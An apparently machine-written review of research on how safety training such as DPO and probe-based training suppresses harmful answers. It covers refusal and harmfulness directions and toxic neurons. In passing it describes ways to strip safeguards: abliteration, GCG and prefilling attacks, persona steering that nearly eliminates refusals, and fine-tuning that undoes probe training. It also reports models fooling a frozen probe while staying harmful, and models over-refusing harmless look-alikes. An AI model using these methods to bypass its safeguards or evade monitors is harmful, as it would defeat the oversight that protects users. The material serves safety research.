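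If "fake" and "bomb" share a feature, penalizing "fake" can also suppress "bomb", even though "bomb" was not penalized. This is the concept-level explanation. In the surface-level explanation, the penalty suppresses "fake" itself in other contexts, which requires no shared feature. Both effects can occur in the same training step.

The numbers would be identical if the first coordinate stood for "noun that follows *Use a* in a list of instructions" instead of harm. A fall in the probability of an unseen word is therefore evidence of some shared feature, but further tests are needed to identify which one.

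A concept of harm could also act through the context. If harmful requests have similar activations, $h \cdot h'$ is larger for two harmful requests than for a harmful and a harmless one. A penalty on "Here are some ways" would then suppress that opener mostly after harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues' result for the laboratory and etiquette questions fits this pattern, although their training also included harmless dialogues that would have protected the etiquette answer. In such a case, the answers share words, as the surface-level explanation requires, but the model's representation of the request determines where those words are suppressed.

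### The squeezing effect

The output-layer formula has another consequence, which the example above hides because its probabilities are fairly even. For two different tokens in the same context, the formula becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{output}} = \eta\,|h|^2\Big(p_y + p_{y'} - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

Penalizing one token also lowers the log-probability of another when both are unlikely and a third token dominates. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and training penalizes the second. With $|h| = 1$, the log-probabilities of the third and fourth tokens fall by 0.72η and 0.75η, and only that of the leading token rises, by 0.14η. These changes do not depend on the output vectors.

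The penalty raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The leading token's score rises by 0.90η and the fourth token's by only 0.01η. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so the fourth token's probability falls even though its score rises.

Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. In their analysis, which holds the activations fixed, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalized token and always raises that of the most likely alternative. The effect on the remaining tokens is worse when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalized token was already unlikely. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced the effect in a three-class classifier. They trained it to predict class 0, then penalized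 class 1. Class 2 also became less likely, although the penalty didn't target it.

Language models show the same pattern. Ren fine-tuned small models on preferred answers for ten epochs and then switched to DPO. The probability of almost every answer Ren tracked began to fall faster, including the preferred answers and random strings of words that never occurred in training. The lost probability moved to whichever token the model already ranked first at each position. These tokens don't necessarily form a sensible sentence, which may be why heavy DPO training can leave a model repeating itself.

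The preferred answer in each DPO pair fully prevents this only at the first token, where both answers share a context and the terms that cause squeezing cancel. At later tokens, the two answers have different contexts, so the cancellation weakens. A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word, so nearly all of a DPO penalty on a harmful answer applies to tokens where these terms cancel very little.

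Squeezing could therefore make an unfamiliar harmful answer less likely without any shared phrase or concept. If squeezing accounted for much of the ripple effect, that would be a problem for both explanations, but it can't easily explain how the effect began. Before safety training, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model predicted held-out harmful answers well, so many of their tokens must have been its first choice, and squeezing raises the probability of first-choice tokens. Once something else had pushed those tokens out of first place, squeezing could have made them much less likely. That might help explain perplexities worse than uniform guessing. A useful control would be to track harmless answers or random strings that were initially as unlikely as the harmful answers after the same requests.

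Some known remedies suit safety training better than others. Ren fine-tunes the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO penalizes them. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred the resulting model's answers 69% of the time, and Claude 60%. But if the rejected answers are harmful, this method first teaches the model to give them, a risk that Ren acknowledges. Luo and colleagues instead modify the optimizer. In their tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this stopped the model's top-ranked answers from becoming more likely and raised the probability of preferred answers. Reinforcement learning should also squeeze less than DPO on a fixed dataset, because it penalizes answers that the model was likely to give.

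### When a penalty lowers refusals

Razin and colleagues studied a related failure in which preference training makes the preferred answer less likely, even as its lead over the rejected answer grows. They call this likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, they used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted toward "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

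The formula for the earlier layers explains why. Raising $y^+$ and lowering $y^-$ in the same context changes the log-probability of a third token $z$ in proportion to

$$(w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}) \cdot w_z$$

plus a constant that is the same for every such token. "No" and "Never" have much of their meaning in common, and the subtraction removes most of it. What remains may have little to do with negation, and "Yes" can happen to lie in that direction.

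This matters for safety training because the two answers in a pair are often both refusals. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, sampled two answers to each request, and labeled a refusal as better than a non-refusal. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop on held-out requests was similar. The training had no goal other than refusal, so a trade-off against helpfulness can't explain the result.

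Penalizing one refusal made other refusals less likely, including refusals of requests outside the training set, which is the ripple effect in reverse. The mechanism that spreads a penalty between answers evidently works for any kind of answer, so a broad effect is not by itself a sign that the model has a special representation of harm.

To find out which pairs lower the preferred answer's probability, Razin and colleagues calculated a similarity score from the model's activations. They added up the activations over each answer, took the inner product of the two totals, and subtracted the squared magnitude of the preferred answer's total. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability when the scores were higher. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, didn't predict these losses. Keeping only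 the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for answer length, prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a refusal-imitation term to the training loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

The failure of edit distance is only weak evidence against the surface-level explanation. The score concerns how two answers to the same request interfere, not how a penalty affects responses to new requests, and activations carry information about phrasing as well as meaning.

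A milder version of the problem occurs in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports cases where GRPO barely raises the probability of correct answers, or even lowers it, because of the penalty on incorrect ones. Ren traces part of this to words that correct and incorrect solutions share. An incorrect solution to a mathematics problem often contains several correct steps, and GRPO penalizes all of its tokens equally. In one example, the model lists the primes below 30 correctly and then miscounts the odd ones, so the penalty also applies to the list, which correct solutions contain too.

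Ren used the output-layer formula to predict which problems would suffer most from this. The ten problems with the highest predicted interference included five of the ten most affected in one small Qwen model and six in another, compared with about two for a random ranking. The formula has some predictive power in real models even though it has no term for meaning. We would expect this from the surface-level explanation, at least where answers share as much text as two attempts at the same problem do. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) adds that the interference grows when the incorrect answers are improbable and when their activations resemble those of correct ones.

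### From one step to a whole training run

The explanation so far covers small steps, but a training run has many. Wang and colleagues argue that a single-step account can be misleading because the effect of a penalty may change as the model changes, and other terms in the loss may counteract it.

They tested this with a method they call endpoint probing. They collected the answers that a fully trained model gave to held-out prompts, then went back to earlier checkpoints and measured whether the penalty was pushing the model toward those answers or away from them. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ for the loss on the final answers and $\mathcal{L}^-$ for the penalty, the measure is

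$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^-$$

A positive value means that the penalty moves the model toward its eventual answers. This value is the same kind of inner product as in the derivation above, and it tracked the actual effect of one training step almost perfectly for both DPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The approximation therefore seems sound for a single step, but it is still unclear whether the effects add up over many steps.

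Wang and colleagues used negative preference optimization (NPO) alone to train two Llama models to unlearn a set of 200 examples, and the penalty pushed the models steadily toward their final answers throughout training. Because the test prompts were rewordings of the training prompts, this shows that the effect is stable across wordings but not whether it is stable across subjects.

Early in DPO training, the term for preferred answers pushed the model toward the answers it eventually gave, while the penalty pushed it away from them. The two swapped roles late in training, but only on prompts from a different dataset. Both terms seem to have been useful even when they pushed away from those answers, since removing the penalty early or the preferred-answer term late made the model's answers worse.

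In PPO and GRPO, the penalty mostly pushed the model away from the final answers, while the reward for good answers pushed it toward them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the model exploring alternatives. If so, how far a penalty's effects reach in reinforcement learning may depend less on the direct spread derived above than on which new answers the model tries and gets rewarded for.

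None of these were safety tasks. The DPO and PPO experiments concerned helpfulness, the GRPO experiment concerned the use of software tools, and the unlearning data was unrelated to harm. The method also takes the final answers as given, so it can't distinguish a push toward safer answers from a push toward gibberish. Still, the late effect in DPO is a reason to be careful about short experiments, because a run that stops early could miss the stage at which the penalty begins to affect answers to unfamiliar prompts.

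### How strongly are harmful and harmless requests coupled?

Given this derivation, it makes sense to measure the coupling between requests directly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* for 25 toxic requests, 25 harmless requests that look toxic and 25 ordinary ones. For each pair, they estimated how much a training step on one request would change the scores for the first token of the answer to the other.

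The coupling between toxic requests and requests that only look toxic was high before refusal training and stayed high throughout it. As the model became more likely to refuse toxic requests, it also became more likely to refuse the look-alikes. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals apparently relies on similarities formed in pretraining and does little to change them.

Lu and colleagues then added a short training stage that pushed the two groups' activations apart. The coupling fell, and the same refusal training afterwards spread less to harmless requests. On one large set of look-alikes, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% instead of 34%, while the share of safe responses to toxic requests hardly changed, at 94% instead of 95%. This is better evidence than the measurement alone, because it shows that changing the similarity changes the spread. (The extra stage also altered the model in other ways, so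 the coupling may not deserve all the credit.)

The finding tends to support the surface-level explanation, because requests that share wording but not harm were strongly coupled. However, coupling is measured as the overall size of a matrix, which is always positive, so it shows how much one request affects another but not whether a given token's probability rises or falls. Toxic-looking requests were also more strongly coupled to ordinary requests than ordinary requests were to one another, so part of their high coupling may be unrelated to toxicity or toxic wording.

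Lu and colleagues studied refusal imitation rather than penalties, but the coupling depends only on the model and the two requests, so a penalty on the first token of a harmful answer to one request would affect the other through the same coupling. This result does not cover later tokens, where a penalty on a whole answer has most of its effect and where words like "bomb" occur. A comparable measurement for those tokens would take pairs of harmful answers with no words in common and pairs of harmless answers matched for format, and check in which pairs the two gradients point the same way.

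## Do models represent harm in general, and can training act on that representation?

In the worked example above, a penalty on "fake" lowered the probability of "bomb" only because one coordinate represented harm. Real models seem to have something like this coordinate. A simple probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in several families of models, even before safety training. But the direction it finds varies with the tokens researchers look at and the kind of harm. In a 2026 experiment, training against such a probe made harmful answers rare, but only when the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed.

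### How to compute a harmfulness direction

The usual method starts with a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Researchers record the activation for each request at a chosen layer and token, average each set, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The harm score of a new request with activation $h$ is then $d \cdot h$. A linear probe also gives a direction, but one found by training, which adjusts $d$ and a constant $b$ until $d \cdot h + b$ is positive for as many harmful examples as possible and negative for the harmless ones. The standard metric for both methods is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

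Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed harmfulness directions for 12 small models from four families. Each family supplied a base model with pretraining only, an instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" model, whose weights no longer produce the direction that controls refusal. With 100 requests of each kind, the difference of means reached an average AUROC of 0.975, and a direction optimized for separation reached 0.982. The optimized direction also worked on two harmful benchmarks that played no part in the fitting, with AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.962 against ordinary instructions. (These numbers flatter the method somewhat. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, the difference of means caught only 71% of harmful ones.)

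The base models matter most because the concept-level explanation requires a representation that exists before safety training and that a penalty can reuse. In three of the four families, the base model's direction worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model as that model's own direction, with an AUROC at most 0.010 lower. The exception was Gemma-3, whose direction turned by 73° between the base and instruction-tuned versions, although a direction fitted separately to each version worked well.

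A probe can succeed by using information that isn't about harm. Every harmful request in Llorente-Saguer's fitting data ended with a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier that used only the last punctuation mark would have scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting, but two datasets from different sources will differ in other ways that are harder to spot.

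Several different directions can evidently separate harmful from harmless requests, so a probe's high score doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses. Llorente-Saguer summarized the same layer's activations in two ways, once by taking the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens and once by using only the prompt's last token. The resulting directions were about 73° apart. Two random directions in a space this large would be very close to 90° apart, so these overlap more than chance but not by much. Each direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.90 even when applied to the other summary. Removing the last-token direction from the activations made almost no difference to detection with the all-token summary.

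### Harm or refusal?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They found the direction with the same subtraction as above, using activations from the end of the prompt. But a safety-trained model refuses mostly harmful requests, so the subtraction can't separate harmfulness from refusal.

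The accepted harmful requests described earlier help to separate harm from refusal, because they looked harmful at the end of the instruction and harmless at the end of the prompt. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports the reverse for harmless requests that the model refused, which lay near other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and near refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. This suggests that the first position encodes harm and the second encodes the coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues chose these positions because deleting the chat format's closing markers, which follow the instruction, made models refuse far less often. Neighboring positions didn't show the harm pattern, so the finding depends heavily on one token.

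The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 (an angle of roughly 84°). Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse, so refusal alone couldn't show that the two directions have different effects.

They next asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

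The change to "Certainly" is the strong result, because a signal to refuse should push the model away from that word. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. "No" is the correct answer for the cake but also a refusal word, so the direction could have produced it whether or not it affected the model's judgment of harm. When a reader raised a similar point about the test, the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, eliciting refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

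Other evidence also suggests that the harm signal is at least partly distinct from refusal. Llorente-Saguer's abliterated models had lost the refusal direction, but their AUROCs were within 0.003 of those for the ordinary instruction-tuned models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found little change in the harmfulness reading. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models could also still recognize harmful requests.

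Refusal depends on more than the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting prompts that told the model to be compliant with prompts that told it not to be. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18), so adding it didn't simply cancel the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer barely restored refusals, but adding it at two later layers brought the rate back to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal and that the persona determines whether the model expresses it.

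The main evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but the direction had been added at that same layer, so the removal mostly undid the addition. Removing it at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9%, against 1.6% for a random direction, which at least shows that the later layers matter. The steering also made 56.2% of the model's answers incoherent, and only 42.2% complied. Still, if a change so late in the network can switch refusals off, a low refusal rate is a poor guide to whether a model has represented a request as harmful.

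### Harm or vocabulary?

A direction that only tracked alarming words would give high scores to harmless look-alikes such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Llorente-Saguer used 250 of these look-alikes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. The optimized direction separated the two held-out sets of harmful requests from them with AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.975, so it probably tracks more than words like "kill".

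Both figures are higher than those against ordinary instructions, even though look-alikes should be the harder test. One possible reason is that XSTest consists mostly of questions while the harmful benchmarks consist mostly of commands, and a direction could pick up some of that difference. A better comparison would match the two sets for grammar as well as vocabulary.

*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a study of the open model Olmo 3 7B with experiments by Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace, similarly found that a high AUROC on requests from the fitting dataset is often misleading, because the probe can rely on superficial cues in wording and structure. Tests on other datasets are more trustworthy, which is one reason to take Llorente-Saguer's results on held-out benchmarks fairly seriously.

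### One kind of harm or many?

The ripple effect runs from one kind of harm to another, so it matters whether a model represents theft and bombs along the same direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary by risk category, which suggests that it may not. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* computed separate directions for categories such as violence, privacy and financial crime, and followed them through training. The directions never converged to one, but they occupied a shared, structured region and changed together. This is probably because the model's representations shifted broadly, rather than because it learned about each kind of harm separately.

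*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) also finds common structure among kinds of harm. It fits probes to narrower kinds of harm and examines the space that the probes' directions span. Steering along the dominant direction of that space nearly eliminated harmful output and reduced usefulness only slightly. This suggests that a single direction can be used to control many harms, but it doesn't show whether ordinary safety training acts on that direction.

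Models may also represent refusal in more than one way. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found consistent refusal directions across categories of harm, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Joad and colleagues' categories include reasons for declining that are unrelated to harm, such as an incomplete request.

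Partial overlap between directions would still let a penalty spread. Suppose training moves an activation by a distance $s$ against the theft direction $d_1$. Its reading along the bomb direction $d_2$ then changes by

$$-s\,(d_1 \cdot d_2) = -s\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the directions. At 60° the bomb reading falls half as much as the theft reading, and at 84° it falls a tenth as much. On this picture the ripple effect would be a matter of degree, strong between neighboring harms and weak between distant ones, which is roughly what one would expect if a model had several concepts of harm instead of one.

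### Training against a probe

Most of these experiments read or steer a finished model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests what happens when a probe supplies the training signal. The study used two models that readily gave harmful answers, an abliterated Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation.

They first fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels. This probe reads the activations of answers, whereas the directions above came from requests. At each training step, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe scored every token of them at layer 19. With $z(h) = d \cdot h + b$ for the probe's score and $T$ for the set of answer tokens, the loss was

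$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

A positive score means "harmful". A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, limits how far the model's next-token probabilities drift from the original ones on ordinary exchanges. The safety signal comes entirely from pushing activations in the direction $-d$, since the loss contains no example refusals, preferred answers or penalties on particular words.

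Training against a frozen probe failed to remove the harmful behavior. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had shifted the activations of harmful and benign answers together. If every activation moves from $h$ to $h - s\,d$, where $d$ is the probe's weight vector, every score falls by $s\lVert d \rVert^2$. The probe then stops flagging harmful answers, even though their activations are as far from those of benign answers as before.

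In the version that worked, the researchers trained the probe a little further after every change to the model, using the same 1,500 labeled answers with recomputed activations. Shifting all the activations together then doesn't help, because the probe's threshold shifts too. They also tried a more flexible detector made of 16 nonlinear probes, which flags a token if any of the probes does.

The table gives harmfulness scores on 40 held-out requests. GCG is an automated attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to the request. The DPO runs used pairs of answers from the same source dataset.

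| Training | Mistral, plain | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, prefilling | Llama, plain | Llama, GCG | Llama, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
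| Updated set of 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With 750 examples, the updated probes beat DPO in every case except against GCG on Llama. In a separate comparison on Mistral, where every method used the same pairs, the updated probes also gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability at small data sizes, but DPO caught up at 5,000 pairs.

"Matched data" refers to the labeled answers. Probe training also used a separate set of prompts, to which the model wrote new answers at every step, while DPO learned from a fixed dataset. Some of probe training's advantage may therefore come from correcting the model on its own current answers, as reinforcement learning does, rather than from using activations. DPO's $\beta$ could matter too, given how much it changed the results in the theft-to-bomb experiment.

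None of the attacks targeted the probe. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who optimized a prompt to evade it might do much better.

### What the models wrote instead

The best models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Many responses treated the request as if it were a harmless one. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked compliant but were useless, such as a script for hijacking computers that called functions that don't exist. A large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text that repeated a sentence or counted upward endlessly. A model can therefore score near zero on harmfulness while giving many responses that no developer would want. The damage was mostly confined to harmful requests,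 though. These models kept at least 95% of their general ability and refused at most 6% of harmless look-alikes.

The bomb recipe is also relevant to the vocabulary question. When the researchers fitted a new probe to the trained model and ran it on a similar dessert recipe, the scores were highest on the word "bomb". They take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that partly tracked words would also score highest there. The training can't have worked just by suppressing that word, though, because the model kept using it even as it stopped explaining how to build a bomb.

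Abliterating the probe-trained models changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the same attack raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The probe-trained models' safety evidently doesn't depend on the usual refusal direction, which makes sense because they had learned to avoid harmful content without learning to refuse.

Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations also easily removed the effect of probe training. It raised the harmfulness of the Llama trained against 16 probes from 0.09 to 0.83, but that of the original safety-trained Llama only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which they didn't test: probe training had only slightly changed a model that was still fully capable of harmful answers.

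### Does an output penalty do the same thing?

Linear probes could still detect harm after this training. On Mistral, a newly trained probe scored 0.88 before the training, 0.87 after training against a single probe, and 0.85 after training against 16. On Llama, the scores were 0.89, 0.90, and 0.87. The test answers came from existing datasets and from the models before this training, so the result shows that the trained models still distinguish harmful text when they process it, but not what they represent while writing a recipe in reply to a request for a bomb. Even so, a penalty on a representation can change behavior without erasing the concept.

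The penalty may not have acted on one fixed concept of harm. The updated probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training, so its final direction was almost unrelated to its initial one. At each step, the penalty acted on whatever separated harmful answers from benign ones at that point. This could have been a single concept whose encoding changed, or a series of different cues.

Harm can also remain readable inside a model after safety training that uses no probe penalty. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models of three sizes on safe answers to harmful requests. They then translated activations from the middle and later layers into lists of the 20 words each activation most favored. While the models were refusing, the lists included words for harmful methods, such as "phishing". Models that had been trained on harmful examples before the safety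 training refused just as reliably as the others. However, their lists contained slightly more such words, by at most 0.106 words per list on average, and they returned to harmful answers faster when trained on harmful examples again. Finding a representation of harm in a model after safety training therefore doesn't show whether the training acted on that representation.

A probe loss pushes activations against the harm direction by design. The derivation in the previous section shows that ordinary penalties on harmful answers, such as DPO and unlearning losses, instead push the last-layer activation along $w_y - \bar w$ for each penalized token, whether or not that token is harmful. Earlier layers receive whatever part of that push travels back to them. The harm reading falls only if these pushes, summed over the whole answer, line up with the harm direction. They might, since harmful answers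 contain many words with harmful meanings, but the loss doesn't require it.

The results on Mistral suggest that DPO may work through a different mechanism from the updated probe. With 750 pairs, DPO cut harmfulness on plain requests to 0.15, fairly close to the probe's 0.06, but under prefilling, harmfulness was 0.66 with DPO and 0.03 with the probe. If DPO had suppressed the same internal signal, it should have reduced harmfulness more once an answer had begun. The evidence is weak, because DPO with a small $\beta$ stopped prefilling attacks completely in the theft-to-bomb experiment, so DPO on Mistral may have suppressed the same signal less strongly.

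## What does safety training change inside a model?

Comparisons of a model's weights before and after safety training usually show small changes. DPO, for example, leaves in place the weights that produce toxic text and makes the model use them less through many slight adjustments elsewhere. This fits both concept-level and surface-level suppression, because the adjustments could take effect in response to a broad concept of harm or to a few familiar cues.

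### Keys and values

Much of this research looks at the feedforward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each block as a collection of detectors. For an incoming activation $x$, the block computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

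Each $i$ indexes one neuron. The score $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the activation $x$ contains the pattern that the neuron's key vector $k_i$ detects. The function $f$ turns this score into a coefficient $m_i$, which is roughly zero when the score is negative. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by $m_i$, to the running sum. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens that vector makes more likely.

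To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They collected the 25 passages that best matched each key and asked graduate students to describe what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns mostly involved wording in the lower layers, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. So a key can detect a surface cue or something closer to a concept, and a penalty could act through either kind of key.

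Training can weaken a neuron's harmful contribution by changing its value vector, by changing its key, or by changing earlier layers so that the activation it receives no longer matches its key. Only changing the value vector removes the harmful output the neuron would produce if it were activated.

### The dispute over toxic neurons

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined which of these happens when DPO makes GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. "Toxic" here means obscene or insulting, a much narrower category than harmful.

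Researchers trained a toxicity probe on about 560,000 labeled comments, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer cut average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.245, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the model with DPO instead, on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, cut it to 0.208.

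DPO hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Throughout the network, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But the toxic neurons' coefficients fell, because earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the toxic keys.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to many earlier neurons, most of them inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative coefficient instead of exactly zero, so changing its value vector still has a small effect, in the opposite direction to the change. If 1,000 such neurons have coefficients of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by 0.01 in the same direction, together they push the activation by $1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1$ in the opposite direction. The researchers could restore the original toxicity by making a few toxic neurons easier to activate, which supports their conclusion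 that DPO had bypassed the ability without removing it.

Andrew Lee also co-wrote *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which revised this account. To measure how much of the reduction in toxicity came from the toxic neurons, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one version of a model into another to see what changes. They set the coefficients of selected neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO, then measured toxicity again. If DPO worked only by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, patching those neurons would reproduce its full effect.

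It reproduced only a small part. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe gave 24% of DPO's reduction on GPT-2-medium, 16.5% on Mistral-7B, 3.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% on Gemma-2-2B. A stricter selection, limited to neurons that promote recognizably toxic tokens, gave between 0.4% and 20%. (The paper describes toxic neurons as under 0.05% of the total, but 256 neurons are 0.26% of GPT-2-medium's 98,304.)

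The rest of the reduction came from small changes across the whole network. If $w$ is the probe's direction, a neuron with coefficient $m_i$ and value vector $v_i$ adds $m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ to the toxicity reading. This contribution falls when the coefficient falls on a neuron whose value vector points toward toxicity, or rises on one whose value vector points away from it. Yang and colleagues split these two groups into four by whether the coefficient was positive or negative before training. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxicity reading and the others contributed more, for a net reduction.

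The table gives average toxicity after patching.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Together, the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, so it is unsurprising that patching them all had an effect. Patching also left out the neurons whose contribution rose, which probably explains how it outperformed DPO on two models. The finding that quieting the most toxic neurons isn't enough is more informative. Yang and colleagues did confirm the original account's claim that the value vectors barely change.

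A more recent study helps reconcile the two accounts. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) measured how much DPO and NPO changed each neuron. The neurons pointing most strongly toward or away from toxicity changed most, and neutral ones changed least. Toxic neurons may therefore each change a lot but be too few to account for most of the effect.

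Their own method, REPO, trains the model to make its activations on toxic continuations indistinguishable from those on harmless ones. REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, yet its effects on a sample prompt were mostly confined to the toxic words, while DPO's were spread thinly over many words and layers. REPO's changes were also harder to undo in GPT-2-medium. An attack that pushed the model's activations back toward their original values raised its toxicity from 0.224 to 0.660 after DPO, but only from 0.206 to 0.208 after REPO. On Gemma-2B, however, the same attack raised toxicity after DPO only from 0.244 to 0.269, so thinly spread changes aren't always easy to undo.

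### Toxicity or swear words?

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues bears more directly on the two explanations. They replaced the toxicity probe with a direction computed by subtracting the average embedding of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace", from that of five swear words. They raised or lowered the coefficients of 60% of the neurons by 1%, depending on how each neuron's value vector lined up with this direction. This reduced toxicity to 0.258 on Llama and 0.162 on Mistral without any training, close to DPO's 0.241 and 0.191.

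A crude direction based on profanity can do about as well as DPO on this benchmark, so a large drop in toxicity is weak evidence that training suppressed a general concept. The result doesn't show that DPO uses the same direction. The profanity direction may also cover insults that weren't on the list, because embeddings carry meaning as well as spelling. Tests in other languages would be more informative, because they change the swear words but keep the meaning.

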